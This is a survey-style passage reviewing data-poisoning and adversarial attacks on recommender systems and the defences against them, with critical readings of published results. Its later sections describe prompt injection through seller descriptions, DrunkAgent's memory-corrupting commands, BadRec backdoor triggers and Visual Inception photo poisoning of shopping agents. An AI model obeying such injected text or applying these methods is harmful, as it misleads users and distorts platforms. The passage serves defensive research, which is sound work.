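RoHe made several networks considerably more resistant to attack, but the task was node classification, such as assigning a research paper to its field, rather than recommendation. A classifier's answer changes only when the evidence crosses a boundary between classes. In a recommender, thousands of items compete for a few places, so a small change in score can move an item onto the list. A defence that keeps most labels correct could therefore still let a seller's product rise far enough to be recommended.

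### Copying people from another platform

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed CopyAttack, which copies real users' histories from one service into new accounts on another. Detectors commonly look for profiles whose combinations of items are unlike those of genuine users, but the combinations in a copied profile are natural because a real person chose the items.

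The two services must share many items, including the target. CopyAttack groups the source users by taste and ignores anyone who hasn't chosen the target. It then learns which of the remaining users to copy, and how much of each user's history to keep around the target. It gets feedback from 50 accounts it controls, much as KGAttack does.

Fan and colleagues copied up to 30 user profiles from Flixster into MovieLens-10M (5,815 films in common) and from Netflix into MovieLens-20M (5,193 in common). They again used PinSage with fixed parameters as the recommender. The table shows the hit ratio at 20 for 50 rarely watched films, followed by the average number of films in a copied profile.

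| Profiles copied | Flixster to MovieLens-10M | Netflix to MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Random people | 3.9%; 46 films | 4.7%; 124 films |
| People who chose the target, full history | 11.7%; 1,350 films | 5.8%; 593 films |
| People who chose the target, 40% of history | 12.0%; 495 films | 10.2%; 203 films |
| CopyAttack | 26.0%; 695 films | 27.0%; 255 films |

Copying random users had no effect, so realistic behaviour alone doesn't promote an item. CopyAttack's results are modest too, because this test also ranked each film against only 100 sampled ones. The attack moved films from almost always ranking in the bottom 80% to ranking slightly better than chance.

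The profile lengths weaken the argument that copied users are hard to detect. Genuine users in the MovieLens-10M sample had an average of 23 films each, so CopyAttack's accounts were about 30 times as active. They made up less than 0.2% of the accounts but added nearly 5% to the interaction records. The copied profiles are probably so long because people who have seen an obscure film tend to have seen many others. A platform could also notice that a film with fewer than ten viewers had suddenly gained 30 more, all from new accounts. Using shorter excerpts from the profiles would make the accounts less conspicuous, but copying different people for different targets would not hide a film's sudden gain in viewers.

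CopyAttack needs live feedback, which platforms can limit. A later version needs less of it because the attacker can first test the attack on a surrogate recommender trained on the source service's data.

Cross-domain recommenders import data from another service. For example, a company might use people's book ratings to predict which films they will like. Chen and Li (2019) targeted such systems in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Cross-domain Recommendation*. The two services must share users or items so that the recommender can connect them. If Ana has rated 40 books and two films, a model that represents her tastes as a single vector will learn most of that vector from the books. False book ratings can change how the model interprets those 40 books, and so change her film recommendations. An attacker who finds the film service well guarded could therefore register accounts with the book service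 instead.

### An attack with no shared users or items

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data*, designed PC-Attack for services that share no users or items. It learns general patterns in how users and items connect, ignoring their identities, and then adapts those patterns to the target service.

PC-Attack is trained on a public set of Yelp reviews. It represents the network around each user or item in two ways, as a small graph and as an ordered list of neighbours, and learns to recognise when two representations belong to the same node. The attacker then collects up to 10% of the target service's data, starting from a popular item and following its buyers to their other purchases. The attacker must also know who has interacted with the target item and roughly how many users and items the service has.

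PC-Attack next calculates what the vectors would look like if the target were already similar to every other item, and identifies the users who would then be most interested in it. It adds items that those users have in common to the fake profiles, along with some popular ones as filler. This requires no feedback from the service.

Zeng and colleagues added 50 fake users to each of three small datasets and tested seven recommenders on each, giving 21 combinations of dataset and recommender. In eight combinations, PC-Attack had a higher hit ratio at 50 than all seven rival attacks, even though the rivals could use all the target data. But in another eight, it did worse than the random attack, which requires almost no data. Against a neural recommender on the tools dataset, its hit ratio was 20%, compared with 88% for the random attack. The published results also appear to contain a copying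 error, because AUSH, which uses a neural network, and the hand-built segment attack have identical figures in all 21 combinations.

The choice of public data made little difference. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Yelp with either of two Amazon datasets, the hit ratio against LightGCN on FilmTrust, a film review site, fell only from 85% to 82%. They conclude that different services share the same underlying patterns. But the result would look the same if the public data contributed very little and the attack relied mostly on the sample from the target service. Testing PC-Attack without the public training would distinguish between these explanations, but they did not do this.

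A detector found 3% of PC-Attack's fake accounts on FilmTrust and 25% of the random attack's. On the other two datasets it found at most about 10% for any attack, so only FilmTrust shows a clear advantage in stealth. FilmTrust is also very small, with 780 users and 721 items. Fifty fake accounts therefore make up more than 6% of the total, and a target item has little competition for the 50 places in the recommendations.

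### Checking borrowed data

A platform that imports a knowledge graph can compare each new fact with an independent source and delay those it can't confirm. Zhang and colleagues warn that indirect attacks make this much more work. In the graph that Chen and colleagues used for films, an item has on average 27 neighbours one link away, 298 two links away and 1,597 three links away, so the number of facts to check grows very quickly. But the indirect attacks in the experiments were weak. On Freebase, 60 false facts about neighbours did less harm than eight about the entity itself. Checking only the facts directly attached to each item would therefore block the most damaging changes with a manageable amount of work. The platform should also compare the graph with an older copy, because checking the facts in the current graph can't reveal which ones have been deleted.

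Pruning suits links that carry little information. Knowing that a film belongs to a genre shared by 1,000 others reveals little about it, so a recommender can usually reduce that link's weight with little loss, which makes a false link to the genre less useful to an attacker. Rare relations are harder to judge, because a false link to a director with three films scores high on exclusivity, just as a genuine one does, and pruning keeps both.

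For data from other users, the CopyAttack results suggest limiting how much a new account can add and watching for unpopular items that suddenly attract new accounts. A platform could also check whether profiles were copied from public datasets, though it can't do this for histories that a competitor keeps private. In a cross-domain recommender, the importing company may know nothing about the accounts behind the records it receives. It could ask the other service how old each account is and how the service confirmed this, and give less weight to ratings from new accounts.

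Data from another platform can also be part of a defence. Chen, Zhang and Yang point out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Recommendation Model via Cross-Domain Distributional Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training may fail because interaction data is so sparse, so they use data from a second domain to strengthen the training. The second domain then needs the same protection as the first, since anyone who can add false ratings there can interfere with the defence.

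## Laboratory experiments on product images, reviews and descriptions

Sellers supply their own product pictures and descriptions, so they can feed false data to a recommender without opening a fake account. Most of the attacks below target the numbers that a recommender computes from this material. Separate problems arise when a language model treats a description as evidence or follows instructions hidden in it.

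### From a photograph to a score

An image encoder, the pretrained network that converts pictures into vectors, gives similar pictures similar numbers, which are called features. VBPR, a well-known visual recommender, adds these features to matrix factorisation. Leaving out the terms that are the same for every item, it scores item *i* for user *u* as

score(u,i) = β(i) + γ(u) · γ(i) + θ(u) · E Φ(X(i)).

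X(i) is the item's picture and Φ is the encoder. The matrix E, which the recommender learns in training, condenses the encoder's features into a shorter list, and θ(u) describes how much the user likes each entry in that list. The first two terms come from interaction records, so they carry no information about a new item, and its picture determines how it ranks against other new items.

Suppose Ana's θ is (0.8, 0.1) and the photo of a new sandal condenses to (0.2, 0.6). The sandal's visual score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.22. The photo of a best-selling shoe condenses to (0.9, 0.3), which gives a score of 0.75. If the seller alters the sandal's photo so that its features lie halfway between its original features and the shoe's, the sandal's score more than doubles, to 0.485.

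Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, give a practical reason to focus on new items. A platform can stop sellers from replacing a picture once the item has started to attract clicks, but every item starts out with none. Marketplaces where private sellers offer unique goods receive new items constantly.

### Changing the pixels

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. In a simple encoder, raising any value by one level might move a feature by 0.001, up for some values and down for others. Random one-level changes to all the values would mostly cancel out, moving the feature by about 0.4. An attacker who knows the encoder could choose the direction of each change so that they all move the feature the same way, for a total of about 150. Real encoders are more complicated, but faint changes across a whole picture can have a large effect on them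 for the same reason.

The first such attack on recommenders, TAaMR (2020), altered pictures so that an image classifier put the item in a popular category. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) argues that changing an item's category doesn't directly change its rank. Liu and Larson therefore targeted the ranking itself, with three attacks that require different amounts of knowledge. Their insider attack uses the recommender's user vectors to raise the item's predicted score for all users. They consider this unrealistic but useful as an upper bound on the damage. The expert attack makes the new item's features resemble those of a "hook" item that sells well, and requires only the hook item and the encoder, which is often public. The semantic attack also uses a hook item but doesn't require access to the encoder.

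In the tests, a first recommender selected items that already suited the user, and the new item then competed with them in a second ranking that used pictures. In the illustrated example, the insider attack moves the new item to the top of the list. The attack could change each brightness value by up to 32 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, an eighth of the full range, so the alteration isn't especially small.

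Attacks can also work without inside access. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) found that its attack had a higher hit ratio when the attacker knew one item common to all the targeted users' histories, even without knowing who those users were.

The evidence on whether ordinary image processing removes these changes is mixed. Liu and Larson found that neither compression nor AMR, an adversarial training method that disturbs image features, eliminated the danger. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used full knowledge of the model to alter the pixels of short videos' cover images. Their attack put new videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the targeted users, but for only 0.6% after they simulated a platform's processing of uploads, which re-encodes, rescales and sometimes crops them. This processing may have worked better than compression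 alone because it combines several operations.

### Reviews and rewritten descriptions

Some recommenders turn each review into a vector and combine the vectors into a profile of the item. A fake review has the most influence on items with few genuine reviews. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues attacked these recommenders with machine-generated reviews.

A recommender that ranks by text alone has no clicks or pictures to offset a false description. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) describes two attacks from 2024, RecTextAttack and TextSimu, which use language models to rewrite an item's text so that the item ranks higher. It also describes a defence in which GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites suspicious text before the recommender processes it.

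Wang and colleagues measured how much individual edits to a new video's cover and title raise its ranking. They report the gain in percentile points, so a 20-point gain moves the video past a fifth of the catalogue. Adding a caption to the cover or a few hashtags to the title raised the video by 15 to 20 points, and doing both raised it by about 30. Improving only the quality of the cover produced no gain.

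### VENOMREC: changing image and text together

Agreement between sources can limit the effect of falsifying only one, so Guan and colleagues designed VENOMREC to change picture and text together. Their attacker needs user accounts, unlike a seller who edits a listing. About 0.1% of users, or 39 in the clothing dataset, submit altered pictures and reviews, and the recommender then trains on them. The attacker doesn't know the recommender's parameters but knows which public encoders it is built on and can see which items are best sellers.

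The attack first averages the vectors of best sellers in the target item's category. It then uses a public encoder to find which words and which parts of the target's picture influence each other most. It tries small changes to those image features and keeps the ones that bring the item's combined vector closest to the best-seller average. It replaces the most influential words in the same way, but rejects any replacement that would noticeably reduce the agreement between text and picture. After every round, it recalculates which words and image parts matter most, since each edit changes them. Finally, the attacker's accounts add the altered item to their histories alongside popular items.

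The main tests used VIP5, a recommender that combines images and text in a small language model called T5. The target items came from the least popular fifth of items in three Amazon datasets. The table shows the share of test users whose top 20 recommendations included the target item, in what Guan and colleagues call the few-shot setting.

| Attack | What it falsifies | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
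|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RandomAttack | Histories | 13.3% | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| TextFooler | Text | 2.1% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Insider attack | Image | 8.7% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| Expert attack | Image | 12.5% | 8.8% | 32.0% |
| VENOMREC | Histories, image and text | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |

These percentages probably overstate what users of a full catalogue would see. On the clothing data, VIP5 ranked the item a user went on to choose in its top ten 22% of the time. The figure was 3.8% for VBPR, which Xian and colleagues tested on data with the same numbers of users, items and interactions. This large gap suggests the VIP5 test ranked each item against a small sample of others.

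TextFooler is also a weak baseline, since it was designed to make text classifiers err, not to promote products. With a larger version of T5, RandomAttack put the target in the top 20 for 95.4% of users in the toys dataset without altering any picture or text, almost matching VENOMREC's 96.5%. VENOMREC kept a clear lead on clothing, with 48.5% against 28.6% for the next-best attack.

The ablation, which adds one component at a time, shows where the effect on the smaller model comes from. These are the results for clothing:

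| Components of the attack | Users with the target in their top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake histories only | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| With altered image | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| With altered image and text, changed separately | 7.2% | 56.2% |
| With altered image and text, coordinated | 11.6% | 71.7% |

Coordinating the image and text changes added about 15 percentage points to the top-20 figure, which supports the claim that coordination matters. But uncoordinated changes had already more than doubled the effect of the fake histories, so the recommender did not filter out uncoordinated changes either. The fake histories alone reached more users than any rival attack in the previous table, so part of VENOMREC's lead did not come from changing images or text.

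When the attacker controlled 0.05% of users, about 3% of the others had the target in their top five, compared with 85% when the attacker controlled 0.7%. Promoting five items at once reduced the average share of users who had each item in their top 20 from 71.7% to 13.0%. VENOMREC also worked on DiffMM, a recommender that isn't built on a language model, where it reached 63% to 90% of users. On MicroLens, a short-video dataset, it put the target in the top ten for about 80% of users.

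Guan and colleagues tried three defences on the clothing data, none of which examined the pictures. A filter for unusual user histories had no effect on the top-20 figure. Normalising the text reduced it to 71.0%, and removing rare words to 68.2%.

The experiment also skips a step by altering image features directly. Users can only upload pictures, so a real attacker would have to find pixels that still produce the desired features after the platform processes the upload.

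### Is agreement between image and text a sign of honesty?

VENOMREC's explanation depends on altered pictures and text still agreeing with each other, but the published measurements of this agreement are hard to interpret. For clothing, the score is 0.0306 for genuine material and 0.0033 for altered material. Guan and colleagues treat the score as a deviation in the main text, so a lower number means better agreement, but their appendix defines it as the similarity between picture and text, which would mean the altered material agrees less.

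A second score measures whether the attack moved picture and text in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The score was 0.05 for clothing, 0.08 for sports and 0.0003 for toys, the dataset on which the attack reached the most users. The benefit may therefore come more from recalculating which words and image parts matter than from moving picture and text in the same direction.

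In an invented example, a platform checks whether each listing's picture and text agree. Of its 1,000 listings, 100 are dishonest. The check passes 95% of honest listings but only 60% of dishonest ones, because some dishonest sellers changed only the picture or only the text. So 855 honest and 60 dishonest listings pass, and the dishonest share falls only from 10% to 6.6%. Of the 85 listings that fail, 40 are dishonest, or 47%. Failing the check is therefore a useful reason to look more closely at a listing, but passing is only weak evidence of honesty. If dishonest sellers learn to match their pictures and text as well as honest ones do, their listings will pass just as often and the check will no longer help identify them.

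Agreement between a product's photo and its description is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the seller supplies both and can easily write a description that matches a misleading photo. Guan and colleagues didn't test an agreement check as a defence, so it is unknown how many of their altered items it would catch.

### Band Together: training against coordinated changes

Xian and colleagues use coordination to strengthen a defence. Their method, UAT-MC, is a form of adversarial training against sellers who alter an item's picture and text after the recommender has been trained. For each batch of training data, it calculates the small changes to picture and text vectors that would most disturb the ranking, then adjusts the recommender to rank well with both the original and the altered vectors. Because the platform can't know which item a seller will promote, the method treats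 every item as a possible target.

In the UAT-MC experiments, picture and text changes tended to work on different people. For each target, the users with the most influence on the best picture change overlapped only partly with those who had the most influence on the best text change, with an average Jaccard index between 0.26 and 0.58. Changes that suit different people can partly cancel out, so the recommender trains against a weaker attack than it could. UAT-MC therefore favours changes in which the picture and text gradients point in similar directions.

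The tests covered baby products, sports goods and clothing from Amazon. They used two recommenders, VBPR, which was extended to process text, and MMGCN, a graph neural network. The simulated attacker knew the whole model and could change each vector by up to 10% of its length. It targeted 100 items, one at a time, each with only five interactions. The table shows the average share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target under the strongest attack. It also shows the defence's effect on how often the top ten included the item a user went on to choose.

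| Recommender and dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary adversarial training | Attack, UAT-MC | Accuracy with UAT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby | 0.67% | 4.14% | 2.45% | 1.54% | −5% |
| VBPR, sports | 0.025% | 7.28% | 0.029% | 0.026% | −13% |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.036% | 1.44% | 0.312% | 0.038% | −13% |
| MMGCN, baby | 0.62% | 3.42% | 0.516% | 0.520% | −17% |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.024% | 0.58% | 0.044% | 0.041% | −18% |
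| MMGCN, clothing | 0.014% | 9.13% | 0.036% | 0.032% | −8% |

On the sports data, the attack on VBPR raised a target's audience from about 9 people to nearly 2,600, and either form of adversarial training reduced it to about 10. Ordinary adversarial training provided most of the protection in nearly every case. Coordinating the training clearly helped only for VBPR, on clothing (15 people instead of 123) and on baby products (300 instead of 477). Coordinating the attack hardly helped the attacker. It raised the undefended VBPR figure for baby products from 4.11% to 4.14%, a far smaller gain than VENOMREC got from coordination. The reason for this gap is unclear because the two experiments differ in too many ways, including that VENOMREC poisons the training data and coordinates its attack differently.

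Xian and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable, though a shop might not accept a loss of up to 18%. The training also has to include changes as large as the attacker's. When they trained VBPR on sports goods against changes of up to 5%, a simpler attack that made changes of 10% increased the target's audience to about 25 times its original size. After training against changes of 10%, the audience grew by only a tenth.

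### Edits that a creator can make

A seller can't change a vector by exactly 10%, and visible edits may move it much further. Wang and colleagues therefore built an attack, REAP, from edits that video creators already make. It combines captions, stickers, recolouring and cropping on the cover with extra hashtags in the title. REAP tests up to 200 combinations on a sample of users, and every edited video goes through the simulated platform processing. The experiment used 300 new videos from MicroLens and promoted each to three audiences whose interests were unrelated to it, such as gamers for a cooking video.

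Against one undefended recommender, REAP raised the videos by an average of 32 percentile points, or about 6,300 places in a catalogue of 19,738. The share of the audience with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. Few people scroll that far, so the number of additional viewers would be much smaller. Real creators rarely see how users' scores respond to an edit, but edits chosen on a surrogate model still gained 24 points.

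The meaning of the added words hardly mattered. When Wang and colleagues replaced the captions and hashtags with random words and ran the same search, the gain was still 25.7 points. Users outside the chosen audience were affected almost as strongly as those in it. The search mostly found visible changes that the recommender scored too highly.

They also tested UAT-MC on a recommender that uses the cover, title and footage. The defence reduced REAP's gain from 29.2 to 16.5 points but also lowered overall ranking quality by 13%. It didn't help against edits with new keywords and fonts, which gained 19.5 points with the defence and 17.9 without it. Training against larger changes made the recommendations much worse. This recommender was a different type from those in *Band Together*, but the result suggests that resistance to small changes in vectors doesn't carry over to realistic edits.

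Training directly on realistic edits had drawbacks too. When the training penalised only increases in an edited video's score, the recommender learned to lower the score of anything that looked edited. An honest creator who repeated the title on the cover lost about 40 percentile points. Penalising changes in either direction reduced this loss to 6.7 points, but REAP still gained 16.4 points.

### Ranking new videos by their footage

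Wang and colleagues then stopped relying on covers and titles to rank new videos. Their Evidence-First Ranking (EFR) samples 16 frames from each video, blurs any text in them and computes a vector e(i). A second vector, r(i), comes from the cover and title. The score of a new video for user *u* is

score(u,i) = h(u) · e(i) + γσ h(u) · r(i).

The user vector h(u) has length 1, r(i) has length at most 1, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the second term when the cover and title don't match the footage. The product h(u) · r(i) therefore lies between −1 and 1, and the second term lies between −γ and γ. With γ set at 0.02, no cover or title can move a video's score more than 0.02 from its footage-only score. The platform can calculate where an extra 0.02 would place the video in each user's ranking, which gives a certified limit on how far the cover and title can raise it.

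This limit averaged 7.5 percentile points in the experiment, and REAP gained 5.4. With γ at 0.1, the limit was 27.7 points and REAP gained 17.4. Unlike certificates such as PORE's, the guarantee covers changes to item content, but only edits to a new video's cover and title. It doesn't cover false training data.

The factor σ, a learned check on agreement, seems to offer little protection by itself, since REAP achieved 60% to 72% of the certified maximum at every setting of γ even when promoting videos to audiences with unrelated interests. Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to σ, because the limit assumes the worst possible cover for each user separately, whereas a real video shows everyone the same cover.

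With γ at 0.02, EFR also ranked new videos better than the undefended system did. When a user went on to choose a new video, EFR had it in the top 100 in 17.0% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the undefended system. The quality of the combined list of new and established videos fell by 4%. On this dataset, covers and titles had made the ranking of new videos less accurate and easier to manipulate. However, ranking established videos by footage alone more than halved the quality of recommendations, so EFR leaves their ranking to the existing system. On a second short-video dataset, EFR reduced REAP's gain just as much but did not improve the ranking of new videos.

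An attacker who knows about EFR can edit the footage instead. Wang and colleagues replaced part of each new video with clips from a video popular with the target audience. Replacing 5% gained 3.4 points and replacing half gained 23.9. A recommender should respond when a video's content changes, so EFR can't ignore such edits. To stop people from gaining an audience with copied clips, a platform would also have to find out where the footage came from.

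## Laboratory experiments on recommenders built on language models

A recommender that adds up separate scores can limit how much each source contributes. In the three-signal example, the description had a weight of 0.2 and its signal stood at 0.30, so even a perfect description could add only 0.14 to the item's score. Evidence-First Ranking limits covers and titles in much the same way. A recommender built on a language model has no such limit, because it combines its sources as text. (In Agent4SR, language models ran the fake accounts. Here the language model is the recommender.)

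### One prompt for every source

In the newest designs, a language model produces the ranking instead of only turning text into vectors. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* lists ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the commercial systems that use language models.

Suppose Ana asks one of the newest recommenders, built on a language model, to suggest a desk lamp. The software assembles a prompt from the platform's instructions, her recent purchases, stored notes on her tastes, some retrieved documents and the descriptions of 20 lamps. The model then ranks the lamps. In an agentic recommender, the model also updates the notes after each interaction, so a seller's text in today's prompt can influence next month's recommendations.

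A seller's text can influence the model by making claims about the product, such as that a lamp is gentle on tired eyes, or by giving the model instructions. The model receives the platform's instructions and the seller's description as one sequence of words, so it may follow a command in the description as if the platform had written it. This is called prompt injection.

### Altered descriptions

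In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared eleven attacks on AgentCF, a recommender in which a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, plays every user and every item as an agent. Each agent keeps notes in ordinary language. Six attacks edit only the target item's description, by misspelling words, changing punctuation, swapping in synonyms or adding short phrases of praise. Three use only fake accounts. The last two, DrunkAgent and Virus Cascade, aim at the agents' notes.

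Each test had 100 genuine users, plus five fake ones if the attack needed them. The model ranked about 100 candidates for each user, so random ordering would put the target in the top 20 for roughly 20% of users. The table shows the share of users for whom each attack put the target in the top 20.

| Products | Best of six description edits | Best of three fake-account attacks | DrunkAgent | Virus Cascade |
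|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albums | 9% | 7% | 1% | 37% |
| Films | 12% | 15% | 11% | 24% |
| Car products | 17% | 18% | 4% | 27% |
| Musical instruments | 40% | 15% | 59% | 76% |

In three of the four categories, no description edit did as well as random ordering would have. The published results also leave out how often users saw the target without an attack, so they don't show how much any attack raised that rate. This matters most for AgentSEQ, a version of the recommender that also uses the items in the user's history. For car products, the nine simpler attacks on AgentSEQ all scored between 31% and 48%. Such different methods are unlikely to have worked about equally well, so the target probably ranked fairly high already. Virus Cascade's 55% in that test may therefore be a modest gain over no attack.

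The recommender was weak. For albums, it ranked the user's eventual choice in the top 20 only 26% of the time, barely better than chance. Hao and colleagues treat the small change in accuracy under attack as a sign of stealth, but accuracy was already too low to fall much.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why small edits have so little effect. After each interaction, AgentCF rewrites an item's notes as a coherent summary, which corrects misspellings but keeps false claims. In the paper's tests, attacks that inserted claims spread much further than attacks that altered the wording.

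### Detecting altered text

A platform could try to catch altered text by measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its words. *GuardAgent* tested this with a threshold that kept false alarms to about 1%, and the check caught only 1% to 2% of the manipulated texts.

The detector proposed in the same paper learns written rules. During training, a language model receives an honest text and a manipulated one and tries to identify which is which. After every three mistakes, a second model compares the texts with the mistaken explanations and revises the rules. GPT-5 then checks each new listing using the rules and the three most similar labelled examples, and gives reasons for its decision.

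| Detector | Amazon: manipulated texts caught | Amazon: honest texts flagged | Yelp: manipulated texts caught | Yelp: honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model alone | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| *GuardAgent* | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

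Half the texts in the test were manipulated, which is far more than is likely in a marketplace. If 1,000 of 100,000 new listings were manipulated, the Amazon rates would mean 880 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the flagged listings would be honest. The detector could therefore help moderators choose what to inspect, but not remove listings by itself. The paper recommends human review for important decisions.

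Synonym swaps were the hardest edits to catch, especially in the names of Yelp businesses, which already vary widely. Training the detector also requires pairs of texts already labelled as honest or manipulated. Because the detector puts the suspicious text into a prompt, a seller could write text aimed at the detector as well as the recommender. The experiments don't address this possibility.

Another defence, RewriteDetection, splits a description in two and uses a language model to judge whether someone has maliciously rewritten part of it. This defence may be hard to apply where many honest sellers also use language models to write their listings.

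### False metadata in retrieved documents

A prompt can't hold a large shop's whole catalogue, so many systems first retrieve the entries that best match the request. Usually they convert the request and every entry into vectors and take the entries nearest to the request. Poison-RAG (2025) attacks this step through item metadata. False metadata must first match the request closely enough to enter the prompt, and then influence the model's ranking. A seller who tagged a lamp with every common use for a lamp would make it match more requests, including Ana's.

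Hao and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how retrieval affects these attacks. Their AgentRAG works like AgentCF but also retrieves records of a user's past preferences, using the candidate items' notes as search terms. For albums, adding retrieval raised DrunkAgent's share of users from 1% to 38%, and Virus Cascade's from 37% to 55%. With retrieval, an item's text affects the ranking both by describing the item and by helping select which of Ana's preferences the model sees. For example, a description that mentions live recordings can retrieve an old note that she enjoys them.

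For films, Virus Cascade rose almost as much, from 24% to 38%, but DrunkAgent rose only from 11% to 15%. For musical instruments, DrunkAgent's share fell slightly. These tests concern retrieval from users' own histories, so they don't measure the effect of planting false documents in an outside database.

TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved text and checks the model's output, reduced Virus Cascade's share on AgentRAG to 11% for albums. The comparison with 55% is only approximate because each defence also changes how the recommender works. Without an attack, adding TrustRAG raised the share of users whose chosen album reached the top 20 from 25% to 40%.

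### Hidden triggers learned in training

Some platforms train a language model further on their own interaction records. An attacker can then plant a backdoor in the model, a hidden rule that operates only when a certain trigger appears. BadRec (2025) is one such attack.

Suppose a seller adds an odd string of characters to some product titles, and fake accounts choose those products. If the string appears almost nowhere else, the model can learn that the string predicts a choice. The seller can then make a new lamp rank higher by adding the string to its title. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this rule, since honest titles don't contain the string. The attack uses two data sources, because the model learns the rule from interaction records and later applies it to item text. Removing the fake accounts after training wouldn't undo what the model has learned, so the platform would have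 to retrain it.

P-Scanner, a defence described in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tunes a language model to spot abnormal titles. Another language model generates varied poisoned titles for training, so that the scanner doesn't just memorise a few triggers. *GuardAgent* notes that research on such detectors has concentrated on unnatural strings. An ordinary phrase could also serve as a trigger if it were rare enough in titles, and it would be harder for a scanner to distinguish from honest marketing.

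### False entries in an agent's memory

DrunkAgent (2025) adds text to a product's description to corrupt the notes an agent keeps. The attacker uses a surrogate recommender to search for suitable text. In the example in *GuardAgent*, the text is made to look like a new command to replace the agent's normal output with praise for the product. If the agent complies, the praise enters its notes and can influence later rankings even when the command is no longer in the prompt.

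In the table above, DrunkAgent reached 59% of users for musical instruments but no more than 11% in the other categories, so its success depends heavily on the setting. *GuardAgent*, trained only on other attacks, caught every DrunkAgent text with almost no false alarms. The detector can therefore recognise an unfamiliar attack, but these texts were not designed to evade it. The printed example contains rows of exclamation marks and an explicit request for top ranking, which an attacker who knew the rules would avoid.

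Pictures can corrupt an agent's memory too. *Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) studied shopping agents that store users' photos and consult them when planning purchases. The attacker makes changes to a photo's pixels that are too small for people to notice but move its features close to a chosen concept, such as an expensive brand of office furniture. The photo has no effect until the user asks for something related, perhaps weeks later. The agent then retrieves it as evidence of the user's taste and uses it to plan the purchase. To attack another user, the attacker has to get the photo into the memory of that user's agent, for instance through a photo-sharing platform.

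Qian tested the attack in 1,000 simulated sessions of shopping, interior design and travel planning, using Llama 3.2 Vision 90B and GPT-4V. The final recommendation matched the attacker's goal in 85.1% of cases. By a stricter measure, which counted only matches that depended on the altered photo, the rate was 82.3%. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the system encodes images, since the stricter rate was still 68.8% when the system used an encoder that the attacker hadn't optimised for.

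Checking where each stored photo came from barely helped (82.4% by the first measure), because a user really had uploaded the altered photo. Qian's own defence, CognitiveGuard, has two stages. When someone uploads a photo, the system adds noise to it and reconstructs it with an image-generating model, which removes many faint alterations. When the agent later makes a plan, the system repeats the planning, leaving out one retrieved memory each time. It flags a memory if the plan changes drastically without it, or if a language model judges it irrelevant to the request.

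CognitiveGuard reduced the goal rate from 85.1% to 9.7%. The first stage takes 0.3 seconds per photo, and the second adds about 6.5 seconds to a request, or 1.8 seconds if the repeated plans run in parallel. A lighter version takes 1.5 seconds and reduces the rate to 13.8%.

Qian also tested attackers who knew about the defence and optimised the photo to change the plan less obviously. By the stricter measure, these attacks succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary attack. The second stage may also cause false alarms, since a genuine memory can rightly change a plan. If Ana once mentioned a wool allergy, leaving out that note would change which rugs the agent picks. The detection threshold also needs adjusting for each field. Detection was noticeably less accurate on healthcare products before recalibration.

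Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memories of commercial assistants, as a later section describes.

### Spread from one agent to another

In AgentCF, false notes can travel. When user *u* interacts with item *i*, the model rewrites both sets of notes:

(new notes on u, new notes on i) = Φ(notes on u, notes on i, feedback).

Φ stands for the language model's rewriting step, which receives feedback on whether the agent's choice matched the user's real one. Suppose a fake account's notes praise an album for its late-night atmosphere, and the account then interacts with that album. The rewriting step may add the praise to the album's notes. When Ben interacts with the album, the praise can spread to his notes, and from there to the notes on the next album he chooses.

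Hao and colleagues wrote four unusual phrases directly into the notes of one artificial user, which a real attacker can't do. The artificial user took part in one round of interactions and then left. After five rounds, 38 of the 100 genuine users had at least one of the phrases in their notes, compared with about 2% when the artificial user was absent. A stricter test looked for the meaning of the claim in users' final notes, and its figure works out at about 15 users. A third of the users who shared an item with the artificial user adopted the claim, compared with 7% of those more than two steps away. When the artificial user made the same choices without the claim, nobody adopted it.

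A phrase that had entered a user's notes was still there one to three rounds later in about 80% of cases. The model rewrites the notes every round, so it must have repeated the phrase each time. The figure for four rounds later is similar but is based on only two users.

Virus Cascade uses this process to promote an unpopular item. An auxiliary language model identifies why popular products appeal to people, then rewrites the target's description around those reasons in plain language. Five fake accounts each make up to six choices, starting with popular items and moving through related ones to the target. The attacker then does nothing more, and the recommender's own updates spread the material. People found the rewritten descriptions hard to spot. In a test, 20 participants flagged 21.9% of them as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals and 28.7% of DrunkAgent's.

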